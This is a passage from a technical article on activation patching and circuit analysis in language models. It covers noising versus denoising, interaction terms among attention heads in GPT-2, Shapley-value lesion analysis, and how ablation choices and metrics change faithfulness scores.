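The ablation makes these heads look useless or slightly harmful in the smaller model, but it reveals about three quarters of their contribution in the larger one, partly because it releases less suppression there. Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in a second family of models. The trend may not hold for other tasks or larger ablations. When McGrath and colleagues removed a whole attention layer from a 7-billion-parameter model, the model made up for about 70 per cent of the loss on factual prompts.

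## Interactions between components and single-component scores

Later components compensate for an ablation, so a component's score depends on the state of the rest of the network. An interaction effect is the part of a component's measured effect that depends on other components. Because of interaction effects, the sum of several components' scores doesn't reliably predict the effect of ablating them together.

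### What noising and denoising measure

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare four runs of a network. Let Y(input, component) be the output, here the logit difference. The first entry is the input that the network processes, and the second is the input from which the component takes its value. The two kinds of patching then measure

denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

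In denoising, everything that bypasses the component keeps its corrupted value. This includes the residual stream from earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer. Any change in the output must therefore have passed through the component, and mediation analysts call this change the *pure indirect effect* (PIE). Noising measures the same component while everything around it has its clean value. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the result the *natural indirect effect* (NIE). The difference between the two is the interaction term:

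INT = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

NIE = PIE + INT

If the component's effect simply adds to the effect of everything else, INT is zero and the two experiments agree.

The denoising and noising scores differ widely for head 9.9, a name mover in GPT-2 small. Across 1,000 pairs of sentences, putting the head's clean output into an ABC run (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.575, the most of any head. Putting its ABC output into a clean run (noising) lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranks twelfth. The interaction is therefore 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281. Another name mover, 9.6, has a noising score of −0.473, the third lowest of all 144 heads, so a researcher who relied on noising would conclude that it hurts performance on the task.

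Copy suppression may explain part of the gap, since noising head 9.9 also reduces head 10.7's suppression of "Mary". The ABC sentence has different names, so when denoising adds "Mary" to that run, there is no "Mary" in the sentence for head 10.7 to attend to.

NIE = PIE + INT holds by definition, so it doesn't show that denoising (PIE) gives the true effect and noising (NIE) adds an error, as the word "pure" suggests. One could equally start from the noising score and say that denoising leaves out INT. Judea Pearl, who defined the natural indirect effect in 2001, used that name for the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call pure. In the indirect object circuit, each score is misleading for different heads.

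| Head | Role | Denoising (PIE) | Interaction (INT) | Noising (NIE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | +0.197 | +0.794 | +0.991 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. Noising puts all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, the number of heads in the published circuit, but denoising puts only head 5.5 there. These nine heads help detect the repeated name, which an ABC sentence lacks, so restoring one of them alone has almost no effect.

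The scores are also averages over very different sentences. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across sentence pairs is larger than its mean.

### When the interaction is large

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of several models by each score and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. One of their tasks was "greater than", in which a model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In the corrupted sentence, the first year ends in 01.

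| Task and comparison input | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word switched between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, the two names exchanged | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, ABC sentences | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, ABC sentences | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
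| Greater than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

At 0.10 or 0.15, the two rankings have almost nothing to do with each other. The agreement is best when the clean and corrupted inputs are nearly the same, and a bound on the interaction explains why. Let δM be the change in the component's output between the two inputs, δB the change in everything that bypasses it, and Ψ the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the final output. Then

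|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ × ‖δB‖ × (the largest curvature of Ψ)

Curvature here means the size of Ψ's second derivatives over the region between the four runs. If Ψ is a straight line or a plane, the curvature is zero and there is no interaction, however much the inputs differ. Suppose instead that the output is m × b, where the component's value m goes from 0 to 2 and the bypass value b goes from 0 to 3. The output is 6 in the clean run and 0 in the other three, so the whole effect is interaction.

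The bound is only an upper limit, and the actual interaction can be much smaller. When the researchers moved the outputs of six heads step by step from their clean to their corrupted values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The bound also explains why Vig and colleagues could assume no interaction. They had found similar noising and denoising effects on sentences in which only one pronoun changed.

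Choosing very similar inputs only partly solves the problem, because it hides components that respond the same way to both. When the inputs differ only in that the two names are swapped, both sentences contain a repeated name, and noising ranks none of the four induction heads in the top 26. With ABC sentences, which repeat no name, noising ranks one of those heads, 5.5, second.

Interactions are also rare in some networks that researchers use to test their methods. Tracr compiles human-written programs into transformer weights, so the correct mechanism is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 Tracr programs from the InterpBench benchmark. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation uses only the variables that its program specifies. An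 interaction can arise only if an operation combines the patched variable with another that also differs between the inputs, for example by comparing two counts.

A method that scores components one at a time can therefore do well on these compiled programs and still fail on a trained language model. Success on them gives little reason to expect that the method will find a backup head in GPT-2, although failure does count against it.

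### AND, OR and addition

Heimersheim and Nanda explained the difference between noising and denoising by whether a behaviour needs both of two components or only one. The formulas above quantify this difference. In the table, A and B are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. The last column shows the *cross-interaction*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues' term for the effect of noising both components minus the sum of the effects of noising each one separately.

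| Output | Denoise A | Noise A | Interaction of A | Noise both | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| A OR B | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify the connections between components by searching for a circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising. They treat connections found only by noising as parts of AND gates, those found only by denoising as parts of OR gates, and those found by both as parts of sums.

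The gates found in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task were tested by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For sums, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The OR gates almost always joined components with the same role in Wang and colleagues' circuit, while the AND gates usually joined components with different roles. This fits the idea that OR gates connect backups and AND gates connect successive or complementary steps.

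The proportions of AND and OR gates are less trustworthy. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, some sums will look like gates, so Chen and colleagues made both searches keep about the same number. But two lists of equal length must each contain the same number of items that the other lacks. The method will therefore yield about as many AND connections as OR connections, whatever the network contains.

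Some relationships between heads don't fit any of the three types. The induction heads and the negative name movers both have positive interaction terms. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated S-inhibition head 8.6, the induction heads contributed less, while the negative name movers did less harm, with the effect of head 10.7 going from −1.25 to −0.62. So a positive interaction can mean either that a component's help depends on other components or that other components limit the harm it does.

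### Ablating groups

For two components or groups A and B,

effect of ablating both = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction of A and B

A larger group has a cross-interaction for every pair, every triple and so on. The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit have about 67 million of these terms, and none of them can be determined from the single-head scores.

On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, for a sum of 0.891. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than that sum. This cross-interaction suggests that each layer partly compensates when the other is ablated.

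Ablating more of a model can also do less damage than ablating less of it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of groups of heads with the outputs those heads produce on ABC sentences, and measured how far the logit difference fell.

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

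The first two figures sum to 6.19, so the cross-interaction is 3.68 − 6.19 = −2.51, or −2.52 before rounding. Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit is ablated. Those heads therefore push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is missing. Ablating every head did less damage than ablating only the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few unusual sentences don't account for the result.

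If the intact logit difference was near the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, ablating the circuit leaves it at about −1.2, a clear preference for the wrong name. Ablating every head leaves it near zero, as expected if no head has any information about the actual names. A low score after ablating a circuit therefore reflects both the loss of the circuit and the misleading output of the remaining heads. Faithfulness tests don't reveal the misleading output because they ablate the 118 heads outside the circuit only while the circuit is intact.

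*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports pairwise interactions among ten heads in the same model. Induction and S-inhibition heads showed the strongest synergy, meaning that together they contribute something neither contributes alone. Duplicate token and induction heads showed the strongest redundancy, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' account that they detect the same repetition by two routes. Heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11 had almost no effect alone but contributed substantially in pairs.

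Researchers also apply the label "redundancy" to the opposite pattern, in which ablating components together has less effect than the sum of their separate effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes ablations of features, singly and in groups, in a model of cell biology. Ablating two features together produced 0.74 of the sum of their separate effects, and ablating three produced less than 0.6. The paper takes this as evidence of redundancy and of the absence of gates that need several features at once. But an AND gate also gives a joint effect smaller than the sum, as does a chain in which each feature depends on the one before. Two components that fully back each other up give a joint effect *larger* than the sum, because ablating either one alone has no effect. The shortfall shows that the features' effects overlap,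 but a chain could explain it as well as duplication could.

### Which backup heads take over

The four backup heads that behave like name movers have negative interaction terms, as components of an OR gate do. This could mean that they stand in for the name movers. To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of ablating each backup head before and after ablating the three name movers together.

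| Backup head | Behaves like a name mover | Interaction (INT) | Effect before | Change after the name movers go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Yes | −0.368 | +0.113 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | Yes | −0.146 | +0.110 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | Yes | −0.100 | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| 10.6 | Yes | −0.132 | +0.177 | +0.097 |
| 10.2 | No | −0.074 | +0.052 | +0.260 |
| 11.2 | No | +0.002 | −0.359 | +0.596 |

Three of the four name-mover-like heads gain almost nothing. The largest gains are in two heads that behave differently, and one of them, 11.2, goes from hurting the task to helping it. Its interaction term (INT) was nearly zero and did not indicate this change. A negative INT shows that a head matters less when the rest of the network has clean values, but not which other components are responsible.

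*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that no score taken from the intact network can solve this problem in general. If a backup is completely inactive, its activation, its influence on the output and the effect of ablating it can all be identical to those of a component that does nothing. The two differ only after the main components are removed. The paper's method ranks each head by how much its ablation effect grows when a chosen set of heads is removed first. With the three name movers removed, the method ranked a documented backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to 40 per cent, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on the amount of damage.

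This success is consistent with the three heads that gained nothing, because a ranking can favour the backups as a group even if some members hardly change. The measurements also differ. *Conditional Co-Ablation* used changes in all the model's predictions, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the logit difference between two names. Both results imply that a researcher needs to remove groups to find backups. The conditional method reduces the work this takes, but the researcher must already know which main components to remove.

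### Averaging over many lesions

Instead of choosing one state of the network in which to measure a component, one can average over many. The Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a group's earnings among its members, does this. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, applied it to lesions. Let v(S) be the network's performance when only the components in S are intact. For component i in a network of n components,

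φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all n! orders of restoring the components, and S is the set restored before i. The value is thus the average improvement from restoring component i.

For example, if we ablate the two MLP layers from the greater-than task and leave the rest of the network intact, we can restore the two layers in either order.

| Order | Gain from MLP 1 | Gain from MLP 2 |
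|---|---|---|
| MLP 1 first | 0.590 | 0.517 |
| MLP 2 first | 0.374 | 0.733 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.482 | 0.625 |

The two layers' Shapley values add up to 1.107, the effect of ablating both layers. The effects of ablating each layer alone, 0.374 and 0.517, add up to 0.216 less than that, and the Shapley values divide this difference equally between the layers.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy network that computes a + b − ab. Removing a reduces the output by a − ab, so summing the reductions for both inputs counts the product ab twice. Keeping only a gives an output of a, so summing the outputs for each input alone leaves the product out. The Shapley values, a − ab/2 and b − ab/2, together count it once.

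*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) compared single lesions with Shapley values in a small network evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, while random play scored 148. Silencing output neuron 0, which stood for "do nothing", made little difference, but cutting its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. This seems contradictory, because silencing the neuron also removes that connection.

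Neuron 0's connection to itself inhibited it, counteracting excitation from an input neuron labelled −4. Cutting the self-connection let neuron 0 overpower the other outputs, and the player stopped moving. Cutting the input from −4 as well restored the player's performance. Neuroscientists call this a *paradoxical lesion effect*, in which a second lesion repairs the damage from the first. The Shapley analysis ranked neuron 0 first among the neurons and gave the connection from −4 a negative value, although cutting that connection alone had almost no effect.

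The single lesion of neuron 0 correctly showed that the intact network plays about as well without it. The Shapley value measures something different, the neuron's average contribution across many damaged versions of the network. Single lesions are certainly incomplete, but this difference does not support Fakhar and Hilgetag's conclusion that they give biased results.

The main practical obstacle is the number of lesion combinations, which is 256 for eight components and doubles with each one added. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, had data on 31 of the 256 combinations for eight pairs of neurons in a worm, and trained a statistical model to predict the rest. The model accounted for 65 to 80 per cent of the variance in held-out experiments. With artificial networks, researchers can sample combinations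 instead. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 random orders of the components, which for 144 heads would mean about 144,000 runs per input. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) reduces the computation by using earlier results to choose what to sample next. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, extend the approach to networks with many outputs, such as the pixels of an image.

Even an exact Shapley value doesn't show how a component's contribution varies. If we treat everything around head 9.9 as a single second component, the head's Shapley value is halfway between its denoising and noising scores, about 1.43. The head's contribution is far from 1.43 in both experiments. The calculation also removes half of the other components on average, which means much of the score comes from networks far more damaged than the one a researcher wants to explain.

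Different mechanisms can also have the same Shapley values. Components A and B each get ½ if an output of 1 requires both, if either is enough to produce it, or if each adds ½. A backup that stays off while the main component works also gets ½, although it did nothing on the input being tested.

A component can have a low score because its large contributions cancel out. Liu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and found a neuron that was highly active on images of a 3 but hardly affected the network's score for "3". They traced its influence along 16,384 paths through the next two layers. The positive and negative contributions were about as large as in cases where the neuron strongly affected the output, but on images of a 3 they nearly cancelled out. Fakhar and Hilgetag likewise explained their paradoxical lesion by measuring pairs of connections and then examining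 the activity of the neurons involved.

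## How the comparison input and the metric change the result

A patching experiment compares two inputs, so it can only explain why the network's outputs on them differ. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Germany" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" with "America". Patching between the two prompts finds components that depend on which leader is named. It misses components that do the same thing on both prompts, such as those that recognise a political leader or those that establish that the answer should be a country. Finding the latter would require a comparison with a prompt that asks for something other than a country.

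In the indirect object task, small changes to the names Mary, John and John give different contrasts.

| Names in the comparison sentence | Right answer | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | John | The identity of the indirect object, since its position stays the same |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | Both its identity and its position |
| Alice, Bob, Bob | Alice | The identities of the names |
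| Alice, Bob, Charlie | None | Everything about the names, including the fact that one repeats |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes when looking for components, and broad ones when checking that a proposed circuit is complete.

Two comparisons can change the answer in the same way and still test different things. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the prompt "The number of a's in apple is". Replacing "apple" with "ada" changes the answer from 1 to 2, and so does asking about the letter "p" instead of "a". The first comparison finds components that depend on the word, and the second finds components that depend on the letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) also uses two comparisons for multiple-choice questions, changing either the symbol of the correct option or its content. Sheng and Fu (2026) point out in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted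 and How It Is Compared* that when two comparisons pick out different heads, we cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether the network has two mechanisms or the comparisons leave different things unchanged.

### Causal tracing with noise or with another word

*Causal tracing*, the method Meng and colleagues use to locate facts, is a form of denoising in which the corrupted input does not correspond to any real sentence. It is a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" with noise added to the subject's vectors.

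In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding noise to the subject of a prompt with replacing it with another subject, such as "The Colosseum". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which fits Meng and colleagues' view that the early and middle MLP layers retrieve facts. The peak was hardly visible when they replaced the subject instead. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

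Replacing parts of the input sometimes gives a sharper result than adding noise. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, replacing the numbers in addition and subtraction problems concentrated the effect up to four times more strongly than noise did. On multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result. Researchers therefore can't correct old results by assuming that noise exaggerates every peak.

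Zhang and Nanda looked for the cause in the indirect object task, where they corrupted only the second "John", either with noise or by changing it to "Mary". Head 0.10 normally helps by detecting that "John" occurs twice, but the noise experiment made it look harmful. On clean sentences, the name movers placed 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". When the second "John" became "Mary", they attended mainly to the remaining "John", which was now the right answer, but after noise they placed 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

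The split attention is weak evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism, because a working network that lacked information about which name repeats might also split its attention between them. Zhang and Nanda ran a more informative test by restoring the S-inhibition heads to their clean values. This recovered the whole logit difference after a name was changed, but only about half of it after noise was added, so the noise had evidently damaged something else that the name movers use. Zhang and Nanda consider this evidence tentative, but they recommend replacing words whenever a suitable replacement exists.

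### Changing different names finds different heads

Zhang and Nanda then replaced the other two names, "Mary" and the first "John", with unrelated names and left the second "John" in place. They counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

| Names replaced | Metric | Helpful heads found | Harmful heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
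| Second "John" | Probability of "Mary" | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Second "John" | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| "Mary" and first "John" | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| "Mary" and first "John" | Probability of "Mary" | 9.9 | None |
| "Mary" and first "John" | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | None |

Changing the second "John" reveals three S-inhibition heads and an induction head, but only one of the three name movers. Changing the other names reveals all three name movers, but none of the heads that direct their attention. Either change alone would have revealed about half of the mechanism. The results are consistent because the two changes affect different information. The first keeps both names in the sentence and changes which one repeats, so it reveals heads that carry information about the repetition. The second removes "Mary",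 so it reveals the heads that copy that name to the output.

### What a metric can hide

The two harmful heads in the table are the negative name movers. Probability is a poor metric for detecting such heads because it cannot fall below zero. After the second "John" becomes "Mary", the model gives the original answer an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most 0.03 on average. The search missed head 11.10 because its effect was −0.022 and the cut-off for a harmful head was −0.027.

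With three unrelated names, as in the ABC sentences, the original answer has a probability of about 0.0005. Measuring probability then detects neither head, while measuring the logit difference still detects both. With noise, the answer's probability is 0.13, which leaves more room for harmful heads to show an effect. The corruption and the metric therefore have to be judged together.

Probability also exaggerates effects near the middle of its range. If a component adds 2 to an answer's logit, the probability can rise from 27 to 73 per cent, or from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent, depending on the rest of the network. Measuring effects in probability can therefore change where a fact appears to be stored. For GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens.

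| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token matters more by three of these ratios, as Meng and colleagues had proposed, but only slightly by one of them. With noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens matter more. The choice of metric can also reverse the sign of an effect. On the greater-than task with noise, head 6.1 looked harmful by the logit difference but helpful by probability.

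The logit difference can rise even when an intervention recovers no information about the right answer. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, and any intervention that damages the network and makes its output less confident overall will reduce that preference. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately. They still trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree, and they warn against using accuracy to search for components. Accuracy changes only when an answer crosses a threshold, so it can attribute the whole effect to the component that happens to push the answer over.

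KL divergence compares the complete distributions over next tokens. If the full network gives token t the probability P(t) and the altered network gives it Q(t), then

KL = Σ P(t) × log( P(t) / Q(t) )

KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers may favour "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. Such a circuit scores very well on logit difference, but KL divergence penalises the mismatch. KL divergence also responds to changes unrelated to the two names, and it does not show whether a change helped or hurt the right answer. It does not reliably detect harmful heads either, since it missed both of them in the second half of the table of heads.

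uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, used KL divergence to search for the inputs on which a circuit departs furthest from the full model. The published circuits for the indirect object task and for completing Python documentation both failed on some ordinary inputs from their own tasks.

### Windows of layers

Meng and colleagues restored several MLP layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer in the same window separately and adding up the effects. When they used noise to create the comparison input and probability as the metric, as in the original work, restoring the layers together gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Single layers showed only a weak peak, at layer 15.

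Part of such a gap can come from the metric. Suppose two layers each add 2 to the logit of an answer whose probability starts at 0.1 per cent. Restoring either layer raises the probability by about 0.6 percentage points, but restoring both raises it by about 5.1, four times the sum of their separate effects. However, joint restoration typically exceeded the sum by at least 20 per cent across metrics, so the network probably contributes too. The layers may compute something together, or restoring all of them may stop corrupted information from re-entering between them. In either case, the peak measures the effect of restoring the whole window and doesn't show that the layer at its centre holds the fact.

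### Six choices in a test of faithfulness

The same problems arise when researchers test a whole circuit. Miller and colleagues identify six choices that define such a test.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, or learned features |
| What to intervene on | Nodes, edges, or complete paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, a mean, or the value from another input |
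| Token positions | All of them, or only some |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

A node is a component's output as all later components receive it, and an edge is that output as just one of them receives it. The last two choices interact. Restoring the circuit in a corrupted run and corrupting everything else in a clean run both test whether the circuit is sufficient, but only the first lets clean information leave the circuit and reach the output through other components.

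Miller and colleagues compared seven studies published between 2020 and 2023 and found that no two made the same six choices. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested their circuit by replacing whole heads with means at particular token positions. ACDC, an automated search for circuits, instead replaces edges with values from another input at every position.

Miller and colleagues retested the indirect object circuit with different ablation methods. When they ablated edges instead of heads, the average share of the logit difference that the circuit kept rose from the original 87 per cent to nearly 150 per cent, so the isolated circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model did. Ablating whole heads had tested a larger circuit, because it left intact every connection between the retained heads, including those not in the published diagram. Replacing activations with resampled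 values gave lower scores than replacing them with means, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at all token positions also gave lower scores than using the positions in the hypothesis.

The scores varied greatly between sentences. Some exceeded 10,000 per cent and few were close to 100, so the way they are averaged matters. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 6 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 5 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 92 per cent, but averaging the two percentages gives 142. Wang and colleagues used the first method.

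Two other circuits were sensitive to these choices. In the Python task, a four-layer model completes a function's documentation with the name of the right argument. As originally tested, the circuit gave the right answer 58 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the full model. It would have looked much worse if its edges had been tested with resampled values, and better if they had been tested with means. A circuit in Pythia 2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays fell to 0 per cent accuracy with resampling, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing, because each replacement came from an athlete in a different sport and so supplied evidence for a particular wrong answer. Miller and colleagues do not think this result refutes the original researchers, who wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found the full circuit.

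### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not have a single best circuit, because the ablation partly determines what the circuit must do. Their clearest evidence is a small transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One edge carries only the position of each character to an attention head. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling doesn't change the edge's value, and the circuit needs the edge only under zero ablation. Earlier work had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, then judged search methods that used resampling against it. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by resampling too, and made all the methods work on edges, three methods recovered it perfectly for both programs they tested.

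Both circuits in this example are correct, one for computing the proportion from scratch and one for computing it when the positions are given. When Miller and colleagues presented their work on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that a sufficiently clear question has a correct ablation, and they replied that this was their point. In another comment, a reader corrected their claim that zero ablation is needed to find how GPT-2 decides to output a name at all. Mean ablation using ordinary web text would also remove that information, but using indirect object sentences would preserve it.

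This conclusion does not explain all of the variation, however. The circuit's task does not depend on how the same outputs are averaged or on how many ABC sentences are used to compute a mean, yet faithfulness rose with the number of sentences. Miller and colleagues suspect that a mean over a few sentences still favours particular wrong names, which is a measurement problem. The difference between means and resampling on the same ABC sentences is probably also a measurement problem, since both methods are meant to remove the same information. Node and edge tests differ because they test different hypotheses about which connections the circuit contains. A clear question therefore settles some of the six choices, but researchers still need to check how much the others affect the answer.

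### What a shared benchmark settles

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark that makes these choices the same for everyone. It supplies a fixed comparison input for every test input, replaces everything outside a circuit with activations from that comparison input, and measures the logit difference. If m is the logit difference, its faithfulness score is

f = (m(circuit) − m(everything ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(everything ablated))

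A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. The benchmark calculates f for circuits of many sizes and summarises the results in two ways. CPR is the area under the curve of f, so it rewards circuits that perform well. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so it rewards circuits that behave like the model, whether the model does well or badly. Mueller and colleagues introduced both because researchers had been using "faithfulness" to describe either goal.

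The two goals can require different circuits. In a 2025 competition based on the benchmark, the method with the highest CPR on the indirect object task in GPT-2 scored 2.43, and its CMD was 0.03, close to perfect (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The two scores must come from different circuits, since a CPR of 2.43 implies a CMD of at least 1.43. A circuit can exceed the model's own performance by leaving out components that oppose the right answer, such as the negative name movers, but it then describes the model poorly.

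Mueller and colleagues state that the comparison input and the metric both help define the task, and they don't present their choices as the only correct ones. They chose the logit difference because Zhang and Nanda had recommended it. Their results can't show which ablation is best for finding circuits, because the benchmark itself uses one of the candidate ablations. The table compares four searches on the indirect object task. Three estimate the effect of every edge from gradients, and the fourth patches each edge individually. The last column comes from a separate model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit. In that column, 1 means perfect recovery of the circuit's edges and 0.5 is chance.

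| How the search ablates edges | CMD in GPT-2 (lower is better) | Recovery of the known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison input, estimated | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Mean, estimated | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Optimal ablation, estimated | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Comparison input, each edge patched | 0.02 | 0.28 |

The searches that used comparison inputs did far better in GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the test used the same ablation. On the known circuit that advantage disappeared, and the search with the best CMD did worse than chance. This result comes from only one small model, and the individual patching used fewer examples, but it shows that a good score under the benchmark's convention doesn't guarantee the right edges.

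The convention has not become universal either. In 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested circuits with mean ablation, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used zero ablation and repeated its main experiments with mean ablation, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* combined resampling with KL divergence.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests how well these scores identify the better of two circuits of equal size, meaning the one whose answers more often match the full model's on new prompts. Among circuits that automated methods had found in pretrained language models, choosing by KL divergence gave the worse one in 18.0 per cent of pairs with resampling, 27.6 per cent with means and 41.2 per cent with zeros. Changing the metric helped little. With resampling, the error rate was 16.4 per cent for the logit difference and 17.6 per cent for a difference in probabilities.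 The test on new prompts also used resampling, so some of the extra errors with means and zeros may only reflect the mismatch between the ablations used for scoring and testing.

The researchers then took 100 of the wrong choices and restored some of the full model's signals from outside the circuit to both circuits. In 96 cases they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking, both on new prompts and on those used for the search. They allowed up to 50 attempts per case. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of connections was enough. The original score therefore depended on how much the replacement values disrupted each circuit, as well as on what the circuit computed.

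Instead of choosing a single convention, researchers can keep the circuit fixed and vary the test. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the same sets of heads under removal and under patching in each direction, without assuming that one circuit will be correct for all three tests.

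## Whether the same circuit is found again on new data and tasks

Even after settling on an ablation, a metric and a type of comparison input, a researcher still has to choose which sentences to run. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, therefore treat a circuit as a statistical estimate, much like the result of an opinion poll. Let S(e, x, x′) be the effect of noising edge e, with x as the clean input and x′ as the corrupted one. The quantity of interest is the average effect over all inputs that belong to the task:

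μ(e) = E[ S(e, x, x′) ]

Researchers average each edge's effect over a finite sample and keep the edges with the largest averages. A second sample gives slightly different averages, so an edge near the cut-off may be in one circuit but not the other.

The effect of an edge varies a lot between inputs. When Méloux and colleagues measured effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which saves time by estimating the effects from gradients, it often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 inputs gives a standard error of about 5 per cent of the mean. An error of that size hardly matters for an edge far above the cut-off, but it can change the order of edges with similar scores.

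### The Jaccard index

Researchers usually compare two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number of different edges they contain between them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

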